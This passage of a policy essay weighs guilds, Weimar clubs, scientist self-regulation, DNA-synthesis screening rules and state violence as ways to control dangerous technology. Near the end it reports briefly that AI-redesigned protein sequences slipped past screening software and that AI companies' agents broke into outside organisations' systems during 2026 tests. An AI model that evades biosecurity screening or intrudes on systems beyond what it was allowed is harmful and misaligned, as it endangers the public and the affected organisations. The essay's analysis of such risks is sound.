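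Unions could also bargain over new machinery. In 1960 the dockworkers' union on the American west coast agreed to let employers introduce labour-saving equipment freely. In return, the employers paid about $29 million over five and a half years for early retirement and a guaranteed income for the union's registered members. The ports modernised without a long fight. However, the agreement did much less for casual workers, and nothing for the young people who would otherwise have found jobs on the docks later.

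The evidence that friendly societies and unions worked as insurance is strong, because many people plainly received the money, but the evidence that they prevented unrest is much weaker. Lancashire had an unusually high share of people in friendly societies and few Swing riots, but it also had cotton mills, and on Caprettini and Voth's evidence the mills alone might explain the calm.

### Guilds

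Craft guilds controlled entry to many trades in European towns from the Middle Ages until around 1800, and later in some places. Historians disagree sharply about whether guilds helped or hindered new technology.

S. R. Epstein defended guilds in an influential 1998 article, arguing that they survived for so long mainly because they solved a problem with training. Suppose a master loses £10 a year on an apprentice for three years, because the boy wastes materials and takes up his time, and then gains £10 a year for the next four. The master ends up £10 ahead if the apprentice stays all seven years, but loses £30 if he leaves after three to earn a proper wage elsewhere. A master who expects him to leave will not train anybody. A guild could prevent apprentices from leaving early by barring runaways from the trade, and it could discipline masters who taught their apprentices nothing. Epstein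 added that skilled workers who travelled between towns spread new techniques, and that guilds mainly opposed machines that replaced skill.

Sheilagh Ogilvie sees guilds mostly as cartels. She studied the duchy of Württemberg, in southern Germany, where weavers' guilds lasted into the nineteenth century. These guilds limited the number of masters, shut out most women and migrants, and pushed down the wages of the women who spun their yarn. She points out that guilds demanded years of apprenticeship even for simple trades, while some skilled trades flourished without a guild. She argues that guilds survived so long because they also benefited rulers, who could expect taxes, loans and help with administration in return for enforcing guild privileges.

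Epstein replied in 2008 that Württemberg was unusual. Ogilvie responded with examples from other parts of Europe and added many more in *The European Guilds* (2019). She seems to have the stronger case on the guilds' overall effect. Epstein may well be right that guilds enforced training contracts, but courts or town councils could have done so without giving anyone a monopoly.

A guild's power to block a technology also depended on whether neighbouring territories allowed it. In the seventeenth century, ribbon-makers campaigned against a loom that wove many ribbons at once, and in 1685 the Holy Roman Emperor banned it throughout the empire. Merchants in Basel, across the border in Switzerland, used the loom, and the city became a centre of the ribbon trade.

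The Württemberg guilds are evidence that a stable government is not enough to make associations useful. The duchy's government was stable enough to enforce the guilds' privileges for generations. Stability may reduce the risk of violence, but it can also help insiders exclude everyone else, unless the government refuses to sell them the power to do so.

### The clubs of Weimar Germany

Obstruction deprives people of money and opportunities, but associations in interwar Germany may have done far greater harm by contributing to the collapse of democracy. The Weimar Republic, the country's first democracy, lasted from 1919 until Hitler took power in 1933. It collapsed after a lost war, hyperinflation and the Great Depression, so it is evidence about political breakdown and only indirectly about technology. But it shows what a dense network of associations can do when people are under severe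 strain.

Many political scientists in the 1990s agreed with Tocqueville that a vigorous civil society strengthens democracy. Berman's *Civil Society and the Collapse of the Weimar Republic* (1997) challenged this consensus, as she recalls in *Uncivil Civil Society* (2021). Germans already belonged to many associations in the nineteenth century, and The Wilson Quarterly's *Why Hitler Hated Bowling Alone* summarises her finding that associational life grew even stronger in the 1920s.

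Berman argues that the national government and the main parties responded poorly to what people wanted, so frustrated middle-class Germans put their energy into clubs instead. The clubs tended to bring similar people together, which deepened the country's divisions. They also trained organisers and connected them to their neighbours, and the Nazis recruited those organisers and exploited their connections. She concludes that the Nazis could not have won over so many citizens if German civil society had been weaker.

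Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth (2017), in *Bowling for Fascism*, tested the claim town by town. From the 1920s directories of 229 towns and cities, they collected data on 22,127 associations, including choirs, gymnastics clubs and rabbit breeders' groups, but no political or religious bodies. They then compared the number of associations per head in each town with Nazi Party membership, measured from a sample of the party's membership cards.

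People joined the party faster in towns with more clubs, by at least 15 per cent for each increase of one standard deviation in club density. In the half of the towns with the most clubs, about 35 people per 1,000 joined between 1925 and January 1933, compared with about 28 per 1,000 in the other half, a difference of 27 per cent. Most people in the towns with many clubs never joined, but a party that was still small in the 1920s gained a lot from a faster start.

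Personal contact seems to explain much of this, and a network of clubs can spread almost any message. Emil Wissner, a salesman in the university town of Marburg, had belonged to two gymnastics clubs since 1904. He joined the Nazi party in 1929 and recruited many new members through his clubs. Another party member had thought of the Nazis as criminals until he found out that a quiet colleague he greatly respected was one of their local leaders.

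Satyanath and colleagues offer several reasons to doubt that towns with many clubs were simply more nationalist to begin with. The link between clubs and Nazi recruitment also holds for clubs with no military or nationalist purpose, such as chess and hiking clubs. Towns that sent delegates to the democratic congresses of 1848, whose members were on the left of that year's revolution, tended to have more clubs in the 1920s. So did towns with more gymnasts and singers per head in the 1860s, and using only that inherited difference gives an even larger effect. This last test assumes that nineteenth-century gymnasts and singers affected Nazi recruitment only through the later clubs, which nobody can prove. The basic estimate also falls by about half when the comparison covers only towns in the same federal state.

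The results count against an older theory that it was lonely and rootless people who flocked to Hitler. The link also depended on which federal state a town was in. Each state had its own government, and some were much more stable than the national one. Satyanath and colleagues measured stability by how long the longest-serving government and party held office, and by the share of time that at least one of the main pro-democratic parties was in power. They treated Prussia separately because it contained about half of the towns.

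| Location | Towns | Change in Nazi Party entry for each standard deviation of club density (in standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Less stable states | 58 | +0.44 |
| More stable states, excluding Prussia | 48 | −0.02, statistically no different from zero |
| Prussia | 119 | +0.14, statistically no different from zero |

In the stable states outside Prussia, towns with many clubs produced no more Nazis than towns with few. The difference between those states and the less stable ones is unlikely to be due to chance. Prussia's figure is less clear, since it does not differ significantly from that of the rest of the country combined.

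It is also unclear how stability had its effect. Prussia's government lasted, but it also cracked down on paramilitary groups, banned political uniforms in public, and stopped Hitler from speaking on its territory for long periods. People in stable states may have trusted democracy more, or the police may have made it harder to be a Nazi. State-level stability also didn't protect people for long. In July 1932 the national government removed Prussia's government in a coup, and six months later Hitler was chancellor.

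*Civil Society and Democracy* (Reiter 2009) argues that Berman misread Weimar's associations and so drew the wrong conclusions about civil society in general. Reiter would pay more attention to the differences among associations and to how well the political system represented people. His point about representation fits the results from the federal states fairly well and is close to Berman's own complaint about the national parties.

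### When the state collapses

Associations sometimes reduce harm when government disappears, even if they are most dangerous where it is weak. Gledhill (2017), in *When state capacity dissolves*, compares Georgia in 1991–93, Albania in 1991–92 and Yemen in 2011–13, which all suddenly lost state capacity. He argues that how strong both the state and social institutions were beforehand shapes how much violence follows.

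Georgia had several wars, in which private militias did much of the fighting. Gledhill cites estimates of up to about 12,700 deaths. Albania had looting and deadly food riots but no civil war. Its communist rulers had suppressed independent organisations for decades, which may be one reason so few groups were able to fight over what was left.

Yemen looked more likely than either to fall apart, since its tribesmen owned about 5.6 million small arms in 2001. But the tribes also had customary law and respected mediators. These mediators arranged truces between the army and armed groups, and in January 2012 al-Qaeda fighters agreed to leave the town of Rada. Fighting broke out during the crisis but did not grow into a full civil war in the period Gledhill studied. He cites a 2006 report that found customary law had prevented or resolved 90 per cent of conflicts. That figure depends heavily on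 what counts as a conflict, since a quarrel over a well is much easier to settle than a struggle for the capital.

The restraint did not last. Houthi rebels took the capital, Sanaa, in September 2014, and a devastating war followed. Albania's calm also ended in 1997, when pyramid schemes collapsed, people looted the army's weapons stores, and about 2,000 died in the disorder. Informal authorities can limit violence for a while after a state fails, perhaps long enough to rebuild it, but these cases give little reason to think such authorities can replace the state.

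Associations would be an even poorer replacement for the state against small groups with weapons of mass destruction, because a mediator has nothing to offer people who want to kill everyone.

### Stable government and mixed membership

These cases suggest that associations help most when public institutions are stable and members' ties cross social divisions. The evidence is better for one of these conditions than for the other.

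The federal states of Weimar Germany provide the best support for the claim about stability, and the Ghent system shows how public money can make an association's insurance more reliable. Yemen is a partial exception, since its tribes limited violence for a time with little help from the state. The guilds show that a stable government can also protect associations that do harm. On this evidence, stability makes associations less likely to feed extremism, but it does not make them open or fair.

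The claim about crossing divisions is easiest to defend for insurance, because a fund that covers many trades will survive the ruin of one. There is also some indirect evidence on violence. *Roads to Rule, Roads to Rebel* uses road networks in Africa to measure how easily states can reach the members of each ethnic group and how easily those members can reach one another. Better access for the state reduces the risk of conflict, while better connections within a group increase it. Roads make it easier to organise in much the same way as associations do.

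In *Ethnic Conflict and Civic Life* (2002), the political scientist Ashutosh Varshney compared three pairs of Indian cities. The two cities in each pair had similar proportions of Hindus and Muslims, but one had a history of riots and the other was mostly peaceful. In the peaceful cities, more people belonged to unions, business groups and clubs that included both communities, and members helped to stop rumours before they led to violence. Riots may also explain part of this difference, because they drive people out of mixed clubs.

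Satyanath and colleagues found that in Germany, both "bonding" associations, which unite people who are already alike, and "bridging" ones, which bring different kinds of people together, predicted faster entry into the Nazi Party. Putnam, who draws this distinction, expects the bridging kind to be benign. The estimated effect was larger for bonding clubs, such as exclusive gentlemen's clubs, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Satyanath and colleagues classified clubs by type, so a chess club counted as bridging even if all its members were middle-class Protestants. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that any mixed club will protect democracy.

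One possible explanation for the difference between Germany and India is that associations help only when their ties cross the division people are fighting over. The Indian associations joined Hindus and Muslims, the two sides in the riots. A chess club where clerks played against shopkeepers gave neither group a reason to resist a party that appealed to both. If this is right, a village club that brought labourers together with the farmers buying the machines would have done more to prevent the Swing riots than one that mixed labourers from different trades. No study described here has tested this idea on a technological shock, so it remains a reasonable guess.

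Stability is also hard to rely on during such a shock. A new technology that puts many people out of work, or frightens them badly, can bring down governments, and clubs that were harmless under a stable government may then help an extremist party grow. Associations can therefore ease the burden on a capable state, but they are an unreliable safeguard against state failure.

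## Can scientists and companies control dangerous technology themselves?

Scientists and companies often have a say in who gets a new technology, unlike the farm labourers of Kent, who had no say in who bought a threshing machine. For example, a company that makes DNA can refuse a customer before the police know about him. If scientists and companies control access reliably enough, the insufficiency premise fails and the state has little to add.

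### Many-to-many

Wittes and Blum argue that technology is making both threats and defences "many-to-many", so that anyone may be able to attack anyone else and protection also has to come from many people. Wittes (2013), in *Hoover Task Force Short Essay #2*, lists what the technologies responsible have in common: civilians develop them openly, the main insights and components are easy to get, newcomers can start cheaply, and networks make attacks hard to trace. Uranium enrichment hardly fits this description, but he thought computing and the life sciences already did and that robotics soon would.

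Defence changes because the state no longer controls the places where attacks happen. If criminals take over home computers, the software company, the internet providers and the owners who install updates are best placed to stop them. Wittes imagines governments that need citizens' help to provide basic security.

Although Wittes and Blum worry that a state that fails to protect people will lose its claim to their obedience, they still want the state in charge. According to American University's *Book Review*, they would give it more surveillance powers, set liability standards for software, and require manufacturers to build in safety features, much as carmakers must fit airbags. They think only states have both the ability to deter attackers and a reason to cooperate across borders. Companies would do more of the security work, but under government rules.

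Jim Harper, reviewing Wittes and Blum, was unconvinced that any of this was urgent. He argued that people's ability to defend themselves may grow along with their ability to attack, and that most people use new powers for good. Both points are fair, but neither is much reassurance about a contagious pathogen, because one person misusing it could be enough to cause widespread harm.

### Hostile symbiosis

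Brookings' *Against a Crude Balance*, a paper by Wittes, points out that Benjamin Franklin was defending a legislature's right to raise money for security when he wrote that those who give up essential liberty for a little temporary safety deserve neither. He was writing in 1755 for the Pennsylvania Assembly, which wanted to tax the Penn family's land to pay for defending the frontier. People often quote his line when discussing liberty and security, which they usually describe as a trade-off where more of one means less of the other.

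Wittes prefers to call the relationship between liberty and security a "hostile symbiosis", in which each depends on the other and can also destroy it. A review in the Stanford Social Innovation Review traces the idea to the biologist Julian Huxley and the novelist H. G. Wells. Wells observed that a body's tissues do best when they work together, but that each will take advantage of the others if it can.

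The idea matters most for what Wittes and Blum call platforms, shared systems such as the internet on which other people build their activities. Their historical example is the Roman road network, which was about 80,000 kilometres long. After Julius Caesar's assassination, bandits made parts of it almost impassable. Rome restored order within a year through executions, searches and sentries. This gave more freedom to travellers who had been afraid to use the roads, just as airport screening lets people fly without much fear of a hijacking.

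So a security measure can add to liberty if it makes a platform usable. In the Roman case, travellers gained freedom, but anyone the soldiers wrongly executed as a bandit lost all of theirs. Whether a measure adds to liberty overall depends on how many people it protects and how often it harms the wrong people, and we can't learn either from a metaphor from biology.

### Asilomar

The best-known example of scientists governing themselves comes from biology. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, but nobody knew whether a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might spread cancer. In July 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments, and as far as anyone knows, they all did.

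In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar on the Californian coast and agreed to replace the pause with precautions. The more dangerous an experiment seemed, the more secure the laboratory had to be. Researchers would also use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the lab, and would not attempt the most dangerous experiments.

Conditions were unusually good for an agreement. Few laboratories could do the work, their leaders mostly knew one another, and there was hardly any industry with money to lose. Most of the scientists also relied on public grants. Restraint without official backing lasted about two years, until the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in 1976 that its grant-holders had to follow. When Martin Cline, a doctor in Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on two patients abroad in 1980 without his university's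 approval, the NIH took away some of his funding.

Asilomar dealt with accidents, and its organisers left biological weapons off the agenda. A scientist who fears releasing a germ by mistake wants the precautions to work, but those precautions would not have stopped a scientist who meant to release one, as the FBI believes Bruce Ivins did.

The American government has since taken over more of these decisions. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* describes a July 2026 policy that bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which covers work likely to make a biological agent more harmful in ways that could seriously damage society. Universities must check all their life-sciences research, including work nobody had thought risky, and an independent outside body reviews the possible cases. Universities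 still check first, presumably because they know the work best, but they no longer make the final decision.

### The FBI and the amateurs

Amateur biologists don't depend on grants, so a government can't control them by threatening to withdraw one. The FBI's early dealings with people working outside institutions went badly. In 2004 Steve Kurtz, an artist in Buffalo, New York, who used harmless bacteria in his exhibitions, called an ambulance because his wife had died in her sleep. The emergency workers noticed his laboratory equipment, and the FBI searched his house and investigated him for bioterrorism. Prosecutors eventually charged him with fraud over how he had obtained the bacteria, and a judge dismissed the case in 2008.

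By then amateurs were starting to set up shared laboratories, and the FBI tried a friendlier approach. From about 2009 its agents went to the amateurs' meetings, ran workshops for them, and encouraged them to call a local agent if somebody's behaviour worried them. Some amateurs distrusted the FBI's motives. In 2011 amateur groups in Europe and North America wrote their own codes of ethics.

It is hard to say whether this prevented anything. As far as anyone knows, nobody from a shared laboratory has attempted a biological attack, but very few amateurs could have carried one out, so there might have been no attempts even without the FBI. The approach does fit the evidence on foiled plots, which were often discovered through people who knew the plotter, but it would do nothing about someone who worked at home and never met another biologist.

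### Screening DNA orders

Someone working alone may still have to buy DNA. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) starts its history in 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Private organisations acted before the government did, writing screening software in the mid-2000s that suppliers could choose to use.

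In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes how gene synthesis companies like his screen orders. Many of these companies belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. The supplier compares each order with databases of sequences from known pathogens and toxins. If something matches, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order. Gammack considers the system useful but calls it largely an honour system.

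Published tests suggest he is right to worry. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reported in 2024 that, in an FBI-approved test, 36 of 38 suppliers filled orders that should have raised an alarm. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* covers another test, published in *Science* in October 2025, in which some AI-redesigned protein sequences got past the screening software. That study used only computers and did not show that the designs would be dangerous. The screening companies had sent out fixes before the study was published.

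The second problem was probably easier to fix, because an improvement to widely used software can reach many suppliers quickly, while getting dozens of separate companies to take an order seriously is slower.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. More than 80 per cent of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Attackers should find it hard to tell which suppliers are lax, and legitimate customers should still get DNA cheaply and without much trouble.

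Hiding which suppliers are lax makes it harder to buy dangerous materials. Suppose 80 per cent of suppliers screen orders and 90 per cent of those recognise a particular dangerous order. A buyer who picks a supplier at random then succeeds 28 per cent of the time, but one who knows which suppliers don't screen succeeds every time. Even without that knowledge, a buyer who can try elsewhere after each refusal has an 81 per cent chance of success over five independent attempts. If the first refusal is reported and the police stop him, his chance stays at 28 per cent. A supplier that refuses an order but tells nobody therefore adds much less safety than one that reports it.

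Joshua and colleagues admit that screening may be less robust than they had hoped, because of more capable AI and new ways to assemble DNA. They also want safeguards on other things an attacker might need, such as contract laboratories and live pathogens, and better ways to pass warnings to the police.

### Why the careful supplier loses

Screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means turning away a sale. Gammack points out that a provider that skips it may win the order instead. This competition can lead even providers that want to screen orders to stop doing so.

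Two suppliers each expect 5,000 orders a year and make $10 on each. Screening costs $2 an order, and if only one of them screens, a tenth of its customers leave for the other. Each supplier that doesn't screen also adds to the risk of a disaster that would damage the whole trade, and this costs both companies an expected $12,000 a year. One supplier's yearly profit is then:

| | Its rival screens | Its rival doesn't screen |
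|---|---|---|
| It screens | $40,000 | $24,000 |
| It doesn't screen | $43,000 | $26,000 |

A supplier earns more by not screening, whatever its rival does. Both therefore stop screening, and each makes $26,000 instead of the $40,000 it could have made. This is the same problem as in Hobbes's game of striking and waiting, and a penalty solves it in the same way. If a supplier that doesn't screen can expect to lose more than $3,000 in fines, screening becomes the better choice whatever its rival does. If inspectors catch only one offender in ten, the fine has to be more than $30,000.

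The law also protects the careful supplier's sales, because customers who dislike the delay can't switch to a supplier that doesn't screen. This may help explain why DNA companies want regulation. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) introduces an open letter of June 2026 in which leaders of American DNA manufacturers asked for screening to be required by law. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI also signed it.

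### What the law requires now

The United States enforces screening mainly through federal research funding. A 2024 framework made screening a condition of that funding, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains. On 5 November 2026, the White House replaced the framework with a stricter policy that takes full effect in October 2027.

NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a policy that requires anyone who receives federal life-sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must check its customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of a DNA sequence) with a system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also report flagged orders and keep records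 for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must not run any job that a verified system hasn't authorised. NIST will test suppliers and screening systems itself, whereas the old arrangement relied on suppliers to vouch for themselves.

A violation can cost a researcher federal funding for up to five years, and can count against the whole institution. Universities therefore have a strong reason to watch their own staff. (They may also have a reason to keep quiet about a breach they discover.)

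The policy doesn't cover private laboratories, companies or individuals who take no federal money. Suppliers that serve only these customers have little reason to pay for screening, and a small group would look for those suppliers. A future president could also revise the policy, and NIST's new duties depend on funding that Congress has not guaranteed. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a report in *Science*, gives the reactions of three experts. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomes the move from voluntary to verified screening. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expects it to make misuse harder but thinks the minimum length leaves a gap. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the rules don't cover the many benchtop machines already in use, and also wants more spending on vaccines and hospitals.

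Congress could require all gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* summarises a January 2026 bill that would direct the Commerce Department to impose this requirement. NTI wants Congress to merge the bill with a similar House bill and pass the result early in its next term.

California has gone ahead with its own bill on gene synthesis, which became law on 30 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1864* (2026). An earlier draft, analysed in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1864 (Berman)* (2026), would have barred sales of benchtop machines in the state unless the manufacturer followed the 2024 federal framework. The federal government has now replaced that framework, which shows how awkwardly state and federal rules can fit together.

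European governments are further behind. White & Case's *EU Biotech Act* describes a European Commission proposal, published in December 2025, that would create screening and reporting duties for certain high-risk products and for benchtop machines. Mondaq's *Bridging The Gap* reports that full negotiations between the EU's institutions had not begun by mid-2026. Britain has had only voluntary guidance since 2024, though ministers were considering a law in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*.

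Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that even without a treaty, foreign suppliers may adopt American standards in order to sell to American customers. Suppliers willing to forgo American business would not have this incentive.

### AI companies

AI companies face the same problem as the careful supplier, with far more money at stake. In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cyber capabilities, the highest level in its safety framework. Axios reported that month that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities. OpenAI can enforce this limit because the model runs on computers it controls, so it can check users and cut them off. The restriction delays wider access to such capabilities only for a limited time, since open-weight models have recently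 trailed the best models by about four months.

Competition can weaken a company's safety commitments, as Anthropic's experience shows. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, Semafor reported that it had dropped the pledge and, under its new policy, would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is understandable, because a company that stops alone loses business while its rivals build the same technology. But it also makes companies least likely to hold back when the race is closest, which may be when people most need them to.

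On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. An auditor can expose problems, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. According to The Straits Times, a presidential order in June 2026 asked companies for voluntary access to their models but did not require them to seek approval. Also that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing by third parties, much as Gammack had asked for mandatory screening.

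During tests in 2026, AI companies' own agents broke into outside organisations' computer systems. AI companies that control access to their technology can therefore also be a source of the danger, while DNA suppliers that check their customers usually are not.

### When companies need the state behind them

In the invented example, both suppliers would screen without any law if the added risk cost each of them more than $15,000 a year, rather than the original $12,000. That is more likely in an industry with few companies, where one firm's carelessness does a lot of damage to every firm, including the careless one. Firms also have more reason to screen if outsiders can see who was careless and take their business elsewhere.

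American nuclear power companies were close to that position after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. There were only a few dozen of them, and they expected the public to blame the whole industry for any further accident. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects their plants and gives each company's managers a frank assessment. But INPO complained for years about the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania with little effect. Its owner made serious changes only after the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant in 1987 because operators were sleeping on duty.

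The American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which began in the late 1980s, had many members and at first no real penalties for breaking its rules. In 2000, Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that its members were reducing pollution no faster than other chemical companies.

The DNA trade resembles the chemical industry more than the nuclear one. Its suppliers are spread over many countries, and customers can't easily tell which ones screen orders properly. There are only a few leading AI companies, and a disaster might well ruin all their reputations, but they compete fiercely and keep much of their work secret from one another. Both industries need a legal duty that covers every company, and independent testers to check whether the safeguards work.

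This arrangement is a fairly modest addition to state power. The state would oversee a few dozen companies, which would monitor their own customers. That mostly takes administrative capacity: a standards laboratory with enough money, some inspectors, and courts that can impose fines.

### Who watches the gatekeepers?

Those customers may reasonably object that nobody elected the people who are watching them. If a supplier refuses a student's order, the student may never learn why and may have nowhere to appeal. A water company that wants to test its defences with Astra's full capabilities can't vote out the managers who left it off the list. Hopkins also warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Large suppliers can absorb the cost of screening more easily than small ones, and the weavers' guilds of Württemberg show how long insiders can profit from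 a rule that keeps others out. If security becomes something companies sell, people who can't pay may go without it. The economist Samuel Hammond forecasts private security enclaves.

Screening protects people only if a refused customer can't find another supplier. The usual defence of private power, that dissatisfied customers can go elsewhere, therefore doesn't work here.

Companies that control access to dangerous technology have narrow powers, and a legal duty can make them answerable. A DNA company can refuse a sale, but it can't search a customer's house or imprison anyone. It also sees only its own orders, so records stay spread across companies unless an order looks suspicious. If the state did all the checking itself, one agency would hold every customer's records. Requiring companies to report suspicious orders to the FBI gives up some of this separation, but much less than a central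 archive would.

The law can also make public bodies responsible for the standard. Under the American policy, NIST writes it and tests the screeners. Lawmakers could also give customers a right of appeal. Fully explaining each refusal would help attackers learn what suppliers look for, so appeals would probably have to go to an independent official who can see the file and overrule the company.

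## Is a stronger state the greater danger?

Unlike a DNA supplier, a government can imprison or kill the people it watches, and governments have killed far more people than any terrorist group has. The case for a stronger state depends on the premise that added state power would still do less harm than it prevents. Bostrom chose to say almost nothing about the downsides of that power. Hanson objected in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that anyone looking for overlooked benefits of stronger government should look for overlooked harms too.

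### Counting the dead

The political scientist Rudolph Rummel used the word "democide" for the killing of unarmed people by governments. It includes deaths from massacres, labour camps and deliberate famines, but not the deaths of soldiers in battle. First Things' *Democide* quotes his estimate that governments killed almost 170 million people this way between 1900 and 1987, and that the true figure could conceivably be nearly 360 million. On his web page, University of Hawaii's *20th Century Democide*, he later raised his total for the century from 174 million to 262 million by adding 38 million deaths from the Chinese famine of 1958–62, which he had not previously counted, and 50 million from colonial rule.

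These numbers are very rough. The two additions make up a third of the final total, and the famine was already well known, but Rummel had changed his mind about whether Mao Zedong was to blame for it. He admitted that his figures for Mexico were little more than informed guesses. *Tito's Slaughterhouse* (2004), by Tomislav Dulić, found his Yugoslav figures inflated, largely because he had relied on poor sources.

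Even if Rummel's total is five times too high, governments killed about half a million people a year, roughly sixty times the annual deaths from terrorism. The Global Terrorism Database records just over 400,000 deaths from 1970 to 2017, including those of attackers, or about 9,000 a year. Young similarly concludes from Rummel's work that unrestrained states are far deadlier than the most destructive groups opposing them.

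The latest data look different, with non-state groups responsible for much of the recent rise in killings of civilians. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) counts "one-sided violence", in which a government or an organised armed group deliberately kills civilians. Gunnarsson (2026), in *UCDP*, reports about 76,500 such deaths in 2025, the most since 1994. PRIO's *Conflict trends* gives 14,200 for 2024 and attributes the increase to Sudan, where TRANSCEND's *Conflict Trends* reports that non-state groups did most of the killing. Sollenberg and Öberg (2025) report that one-sided violence had also risen sharply in 2024, mainly because of Islamic State in Africa and non-state groups in Haiti. Governments still kill civilians too, and in an interview with KETR (2026), the UCDP's Therese Pettersson named those of Syria and Tanzania among the notable cases of 2025.

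But this is not evidence that small groups have overtaken states. The Rapid Support Forces, which Pettersson names in Sudan, have tens of thousands of fighters, and the Sudanese government created them in 2013 from militias it had used in Darfur. The UCDP's category also leaves out people whom governments kill in custody, who make up much of Rummel's count.

In 1994, the Rwandan government and its allies killed at least half a million people in about a hundred days, more than terrorists killed worldwide in the 48 years covered above. They mostly used machetes, clubs and guns. Local officials helped organise the killing, and identity cards that recorded ethnicity helped the killers pick out victims. The state's reach into every district made the genocide much faster, and the argument for using a strong state to stop small groups relies on that same reach.

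### What the death tolls leave out

All these totals reflect who had the means to kill. Rulers had armies, camps and officials, while small groups mostly had guns and explosives. If a small group could release a pathogen that killed 15 per cent of humanity, one attack would cause about 1.2 billion deaths, more than four times Rummel's total for the whole century. The historical record therefore can't show that states will remain deadlier than small groups.

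The totals also measure all the harm that governments did, but the cost premise concerns only the harm from adding to their power. Adding a few laboratory inspectors to a democracy doesn't make it like Stalin's Soviet Union. Rummel concluded that "absolute Power kills absolutely", and First Things says that the regimes he blamed were all undemocratic. His later addition of deaths under colonial rule complicates this, because several of the colonial powers had elected parliaments at home. King Leopold II was a constitutional monarch in Belgium, but his regime killed enormous numbers of people in the Congo, where he answered to nobody. The harm he did in each place depended on what restrained him there.

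### Governments as a source of the danger

States have also created some of the capabilities they now want to keep from small groups. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president did not acknowledge the military's responsibility until 1992. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed, and many of the programme's scientists had lost their income. Western governments paid for civilian research projects partly to discourage these scientists from selling their skills.

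If the FBI was right that Bruce Ivins sent the anthrax letters of 2001, the attack came from inside a government programme meant to defend against such weapons. A National Research Council panel concluded in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The American government responded to the attack by spending far more on biodefence. This may well have improved the country's defences, but it also gave many more people access to dangerous pathogens, which raised *n*, the number of people with the means to attack.

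An agency that wants to break into foreign computers has a reason to leave its own citizens' computers vulnerable too. The NSA reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft's software for years before telling the company about it. In 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a hacking tool, widely attributed to the NSA, that exploited the flaw. A month later, the WannaCry attack used the tool to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, disrupting hospitals in England. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for the attack.

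These are failures of weapons and espionage programmes, and a government could hire more customs officers or screen DNA orders without expanding either. But they show that states can spread dangerous capability as well as restrict it. A state that builds up its own capability to stop small groups may end up supplying those groups.

### How a tyranny could become permanent

Governments usually change after their rulers die, but the economist Bryan Caplan fears that better surveillance and a world government could prevent that change. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), he notes that totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. He thinks they needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power and meant most of it to change how people behaved.

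Caplan points out in a 2005 Econlib blog post that the main totalitarian regimes did not last very long. Nazi Germany lasted less than thirteen years before it lost the war. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China became much less oppressive after Mao. Caplan asks whether this was inevitable or just lucky.

Caplan's answer depends on succession. A totalitarian ruler needs successors who believe in the system as strongly as he does. But he also has to keep up with richer and freer rivals, so some of his most able subordinates must learn about the outside world, and what they learn tends to weaken their faith. If one of them takes over, he may relax the system. Defeat in war and a disillusioned successor are the two ways out of totalitarianism that Caplan finds in the historical record.

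A totalitarian world government could be safe from both outside defeat and internal change, because it would have no foreign enemies and its officials would have no freer country to compare it with. Technology could prevent internal change even without a world government. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, lists surveillance, behavioural engineering and longer lives for rulers among the technologies that worry Caplan. It adds that accurate lie detection could help a regime exclude anyone who wasn't a true believer.

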